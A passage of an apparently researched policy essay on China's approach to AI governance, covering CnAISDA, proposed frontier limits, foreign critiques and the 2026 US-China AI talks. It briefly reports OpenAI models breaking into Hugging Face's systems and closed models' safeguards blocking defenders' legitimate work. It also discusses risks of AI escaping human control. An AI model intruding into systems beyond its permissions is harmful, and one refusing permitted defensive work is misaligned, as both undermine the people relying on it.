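Dong wants "competitive governance laboratories" instead of one global agreement, so that different countries try different rules and learn from the results. This works well for harms that a country can observe and correct, such as biased hiring software, but badly if one country's failed experiment exposes every other country to a dangerous system. Dong accepts that technical research and contingency plans are necessary however people define the risks, but does not say what minimum standard each country would have to meet.

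### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Support for a national institute grew after the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would welcome one. In July the Party's Central Committee set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute, according to Singer and colleagues.

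The organizers settled on a network of existing bodies and launched it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Xue and Zeng helped build it with the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Yao had told the 2024 Shanghai conference that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated." The network's leaders say the government supports it, but its formal relationship with the government is unclear.

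The network's name puts development first in Chinese (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network") but safety first in English. Zeng used the development-first order on a slide at the UN in September 2024, so the founders may have changed the English name later. Each order suits its audience, since foreign counterparts call themselves safety institutes and Chinese officials habitually say "development and security". The difference is therefore poor evidence of which the founders think matters more.

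The association's mandate is better evidence. As of June 2025, it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself, although some of its members did, and it could not delay a release. Singer and colleagues suggest that one unexpected member, an industry ministry centre with little background in AI, may be there to represent development interests. The association gives worried scientists a recognized platform but places no obligations on Chinese developers.

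### What caution has changed

The clearest effect is on official language. In 2021 Xue chaired the expert committee behind a set of ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Nearly the same phrase appears in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and in Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026. Within five years, an idea from expert guidance was being voiced by the country's leader, though this doesn't prove that Xue's committee caused the later wording.

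The phrase has not yet become a rule with a threshold and a penalty. Several scholars have suggested what such a rule might contain:

| Author | Systems covered | Who would check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Superintelligence | An international institution | Slower development, by an unstated amount |
| Xue | AI that improves itself without engineers | Not stated | Developers must avoid this stage |
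| Weng | Systems graded by ability and possible harm | Independent auditors | Physical cut-off; worldwide freeze of affected functions |
| Lu | Open-source models | Regular reviews under a convention | Not stated |
| Xiao | Models with proven weapons-related or advanced deceptive abilities | The developer, with outside experts | Restricted or delayed release |

Weng's and Xiao's proposals come closest to a frontier limit because they specify which systems would be checked, who would check them and what the consequence would be. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, made her proposal in the same collection of papers as Lu and Sun. Hers is the more practical of the two because a regulator could add it to China's existing registration process. The weapons-related abilities are those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Xiao would also let developers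 delay releasing a model's trained weights until safety research has caught up.

Xue's proposal at the March 2026 forum would affect more companies. He called for regulators to shift their focus from the safety of content to the safety of behaviour, because AI agents now carry out tasks by themselves. He cited a study that found security problems in 36.8 percent of 3,984 add-ons for the agent tool OpenClaw. He wanted people to be able to verify, interrupt and trace what an agent does. The registration tests still deal mostly with content, so adopting his proposal would be good evidence that the cautious scholars had influenced binding rules.

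Officials have also taken practical steps. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic describe. The national safety framework covers loss of control, and planners announced in November that they would set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. But these steps are hard to attribute to Zeng or Xue, because AI models also became more alarming in the same period.

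China's negotiating position has changed less. China now discusses frontier risk outside the UN, partly through CnAISDA, and Pekingnology reported that Beijing and Washington were preparing dedicated talks on AI safety for mid-September 2026. But a digest of Qing Yuan's essay on Qiushi's website recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because rivalry between blocs rules out a broad agreement for now.

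That may be sensible diplomacy, but it delays work on AI that escapes human constraint, which the same essay describes as more alarming than the other security risks it lists. Cooperation on storm warnings can build trust between officials, but neither side learns from it how to check the other's laboratories. Xiao's suggestion of joint work to keep frontier AI away from terrorists and criminals is a better starting point. Neither government wants them to have it, and the work would require both countries to discuss what their most capable models can do.

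## How foreign analysts and governments judge the ordering

Foreign critics of China's AI diplomacy mostly ask what Beijing hopes to gain by putting development first. That is a fair question, but answering it doesn't show whether the ordering makes frontier AI more dangerous.

### Catching up and gaining influence

In August 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank that receives Australian government money, published *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* on its commentary site, The Strategist. The article describes China's efforts as largely self-serving, aimed at catching up on the technology and exporting illiberal values.

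Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, says China wants foreign models, talent, chips, research and technical knowledge because "that is what it needs at this stage." Alexander Evans, a former British cyber official, gives a less sinister reason, that no country controls the whole chain of AI production.

Gao's remark implies that if China asks for openness because it is behind, it should ask for less as it catches up, much as Singer and Sheehan expect the maxim to lose influence at home. The evidence so far is mixed. Chinese agencies have discussed restricting downloads of leading Chinese models, which fits this prediction. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could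 buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. A government that cared only about catching up quickly would presumably have bought more, so China seems to want independence as well, even if that slows it down.

Older evidence of a wish for influence comes from an article by two Chinese academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, which Arcesati and Creemers discuss. Huang and Yao wanted China to counter what they called a US-led "Technology Democratic Alliance". They recommended regional organizations for cooperation on large models, shared training data, and help with infrastructure and talent. WAICO now proposes to do much of this, and they wrote the article more than two years before it opened. Because they are scholars, their article shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the leadership adopted it for their reasons.

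The Strategist also finds it "rich" that Xi complains of others overstretching national security when Beijing treats trade, data, finance and rare earths as security matters. Xi's own security concept has covered the economy, technology and much else since 2014, so the charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that American chip controls are wise.

The best reply to these criticisms is that a country can have selfish reasons for saying something true, and that others are saying it too. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted that Guyana and Somalia warned the Security Council about "digital colonialism" in September 2025. Zhang Rui, writing for the Chinese business news site Yicai in November 2026, thinks most countries care little about choosing between American and Chinese technology and want affordable AI, protection for their data, trained people and a part in writing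 the rules.

This shows that the demand for access is real, but not that lacking AI is more dangerous than losing control of it. The Stimson Center also reports one complaint that suggests the opposite, Algeria's warning against turning Africa into a "lab rat" for testing technologies. The warning is about careless deployment, which could come from a Chinese supplier as easily as an American one.

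The Australian critique in The Strategist calls for democracies to strengthen AI governance together by promoting ethical and responsible use, but this would not limit frontier AI any more than the Chinese texts do. It also suggests that China's AI diplomacy may attract little support, like the treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. But joining a body that offers training is a far smaller commitment for a government than giving up weapons, and 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on the first day.

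### Time, staff and leverage

Another objection is that capacity-building, though useful, displaces other work. Diplomats have limited time, and training programmes leave them less of it for thresholds or tests. Suppose a small country has two officials working on AI, with 20 weeks a year between them for international meetings. If each meeting takes two weeks including preparation, they can attend ten a year. The Group of Friends had held seven events by May 2026, and officials are also expected at WAICO, the Geneva network and the UN's own dialogue on AI governance.

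The agenda of the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI filled up in the same way, as speakers raised peacekeeping, disinformation, health, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. The Stimson Center concluded that the Council needed a narrower focus to take the subject further.

However, capacity-building can displace work on frontier limits only if someone would otherwise be doing that work. The General Assembly's dialogue, with sessions in 2026 and 2027, lets delegates express their views, according to *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025). It isn't drafting a capability threshold. The capacity-building programmes also don't seem to occupy the Chinese officials who matter most for frontier AI. Foreign Ministry diplomats handle the UN work, while Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs economic talks with Washington, led the Chinese side when the two countries discussed AI in September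 2026.

Leverage is a bigger problem than time, because China may be giving away AI help it could have traded for safety commitments. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. China offers help through its AI programmes without requiring inspections. A government that already has the training and data centre has less reason to accept safety rules later.

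Defenders answer that the programmes bring countries into a conversation that could later produce limits. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, is a good test of this claim. In September 2026 its foreign minister told the Security Council that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI. Pakistan also warned governments not to use safety as a pretext for withholding technology. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports both remarks.

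A country that joined to get the technology may well support human control and still vote against a limit that reduces its access. The defence therefore works best for limits that apply to only a few developers. Pakistan, for example, would lose little from a rule that delayed each frontier model by six months for testing and then let everyone buy it, but much more from a rule about who may own chips.

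### More people with dangerous tools

The proliferation objection is that spreading AI capability also spreads the ability to cause a catastrophe. Its force depends on what spreads. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful enough model to attempt mass killing. The expected number of such people is 0.005 among the 5,000 China has promised to train, and 10 among 10 million who download an open-weight model. The one-in-a-million rate and the download figure are invented, but the gap is so large that the objection hardly applies to training courses, only to the release of models that have the dangerous ability.

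Capability also spreads without any aid programme. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the accusation groundless. Zhang Rui argues that blockades can't fully contain AI, because people can copy algorithms, read papers, download open models and distil closed ones. This is probably right in the long run, but a delay of a year or two could still give defenders time to prepare.

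Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, made the strongest case for spreading AI capability. He told the Security Council in September 2026 that concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, Roytburg reports. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, his staff tried to defend the systems with closed American models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

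Delangue has an interest in the conclusion because his company depends on open models, but the incident is evidence that defenders sometimes need what attackers have. That reasoning applies poorly to biological weapons, because owning a model that can help design a pathogen does not protect a hospital. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that governments begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

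Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so testing before release is the last chance to keep an open-weight model from spreading a dangerous ability. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which gives China more reason than most countries to require such testing.

### What MIRI's quotations can prove

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is more hopeful about Beijing. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, published in July 2026, collects Chinese statements meant to show a desire to coordinate. If MIRI is right, official language leaves more room for limits on frontier AI than critics think.

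Seven of the twelve entries come from Chinese officials or from texts the government issued or endorsed. The other five come from scholars or from CnAISDA, and Zeng Yi appears in four of those. This makes the collection look broader than it is, because Zeng doesn't speak for the government.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. His view that the race itself is a danger is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the maxim, because a country that rushes to escape the insecurity of being behind adds to that competition.

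MIRI shortened many of the quotations, and some of what it left out bears on the ordering:

- **Xi, July 2026:** MIRI includes his call for laws, monitoring and emergency response, but not his complaint about "overstretching" national security at the end of the same point.
- **Zhang Jun, July 2023:** MIRI includes the runaway horse and the "stop button", but not his promise to "continue to prioritize development".
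- **The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023:** MIRI includes the proposed international institution, but not equal emphasis or the objection to coercive measures.

None of these cuts reverses the speaker's meaning. Zhang did ask for a way to stop AI, and he didn't withdraw the request when he made his promise about development. But someone could use the missing sentences to compile an equally accurate collection showing that China puts development first. Quotations like these show that senior officials have spoken about control for years, so a Chinese negotiator could accept a frontier limit without disowning anything Xi has said. But because none of the speakers was choosing between a safer model and getting one sooner, the quotations can't show which China would put first.

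One entry records an actual restriction, Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement limits how militaries use AI and does not restrict what developers build, but it shows that Beijing can accept a specific prohibition alongside Washington.

The Strategist argues that Xi's July speech is weak evidence of what China will do. That is fair, but the same caution applies to the statements critics dislike. Anyone who discounts Xi's remarks on loss of control should be equally careful about treating "development first" as proof of what China would refuse.

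### Other governments that put development first

Other governments also put development first. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China and India both signed. India called its own gathering in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes.

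American officials have been blunter than Chinese ones about international rules. According to Klare, Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. The Stimson Center observed that Washington had taken a different tone at the Council less than a year earlier. China has kept its formula of equal emphasis for much longer than that.

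The United States has its own version of the idea that development brings security. In November 2026, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne.

Bessent's argument requires a rival to stay behind, but Chinese diplomats say that every country's lack of development is a problem and that weak countries endanger others. Their argument therefore supports providing training places and application centres abroad as well as building data centres at home. India also wants wider access to AI, but the themes of its summit suggest that it argues more from usefulness and inclusion than from insecurity. China is unusual in combining a claim about security with an offer to help poorer countries, while also promising at the UN that AI will stay under human control.

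The American version is arguably worse for frontier risk because two countries can't both be ahead, so each has a reason to speed up whenever the other gains. The Chinese version avoids that contradiction on paper, but Chinese leaders also want to catch up with the United States, and a training course in Zambia doesn't slow that race.

### The US-China talks of 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up. Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for the talks that Pekingnology had expected in mid-September. The agenda included both AI and tariffs. Xinhua's short report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first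 dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. By 26 September both governments had agreed to it and scheduled another dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House defined the subject as "risks and benefits" but left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

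Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that such a channel wouldn't need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. The AI companies, which would usually learn of an incident first, aren't part of the arrangement. Even a willing company can't report an incident until it notices it, and Anthropic took about seven months to identify its January incident.

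#### What the Chinese side wanted to discuss

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time in September had been too short and specific issues would wait for November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects for the November meeting between China and the United States. It says the two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if one side doesn't report. It also says China should be able to take a full part in discussions of AI and more countries should be heard.

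Only the last of these resembles China's agenda at the UN, and even it does not mention capacity-building. The second calls for consequences, which the White House did not include in its description of the channel. Zhang Rui's article similarly treats safety and crisis communication as the most realistic area for cooperation and mentions capacity-building for developing countries much later. Neither text is an official negotiating position, but they suggest that the ordering depends on the audience. Chinese writers put loss of control near the top when the other party is the United States, which, like China, has frontier developers.

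Bessent raised the subject closest to a limit on frontier AI. On 10 November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not require anyone to test models, but it could help engineers on both sides.

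Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the military agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

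It is unclear whether the separate November dialogue went ahead. On 24 November Caixin (财新网) still described it as scheduled for that month.

| Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alert channel for serious incidents | Agreed in September; no public threshold for using it |
| Shared definition of major risk | On Yuyuan Tantian's list; no announced result |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of practices; no duty to test |
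| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| AI chips | Still in dispute; Washington tightened its controls on 16 November |

#### Whether the ordering got in the way

Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to safety measures that might restrict its ability to catch up. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. In a 12 November editorial, China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was still open after the Shenzhen meeting.

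But China did not make its cooperation conditional on getting the chips. It agreed to the alert channel while the controls were in force, and Xi repeated his appeal for coordination three days after Washington tightened them. If Beijing considered barriers worse than the technology's risks, as Fu Cong suggested in 2024, this would have been an obvious time to refuse to cooperate.

The open resistance to rules came mostly from Trump. Hours before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi then stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control, as Roytburg recounts. According to The Straits Times, Trump said he wanted to avoid new guardrails to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*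 (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation of AI. The American policy of putting development first was therefore at least as much of an obstacle to rules as the Chinese one.

An alert channel is still a weak test of Chinese priorities, because it delays no model and places almost no burden on Chinese laboratories. Beijing could accept one whatever it thinks about development. Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin (财新网) that the next round cover what developers must do before they release a system, which would be a harder test.

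The six-month testing rule would be one answer. Suppose the leading American laboratory is eight months ahead of its Chinese rival. If only China adopted the rule, the gap between released models would grow to 14 months, and Beijing could easily cite the maxim against it. If both countries adopted it, the gap would stay at eight months, though Beijing could still complain that the rule preserved the American lead, and Trump could complain that it held back the leader. Neither government is known to have proposed such a rule to the other.
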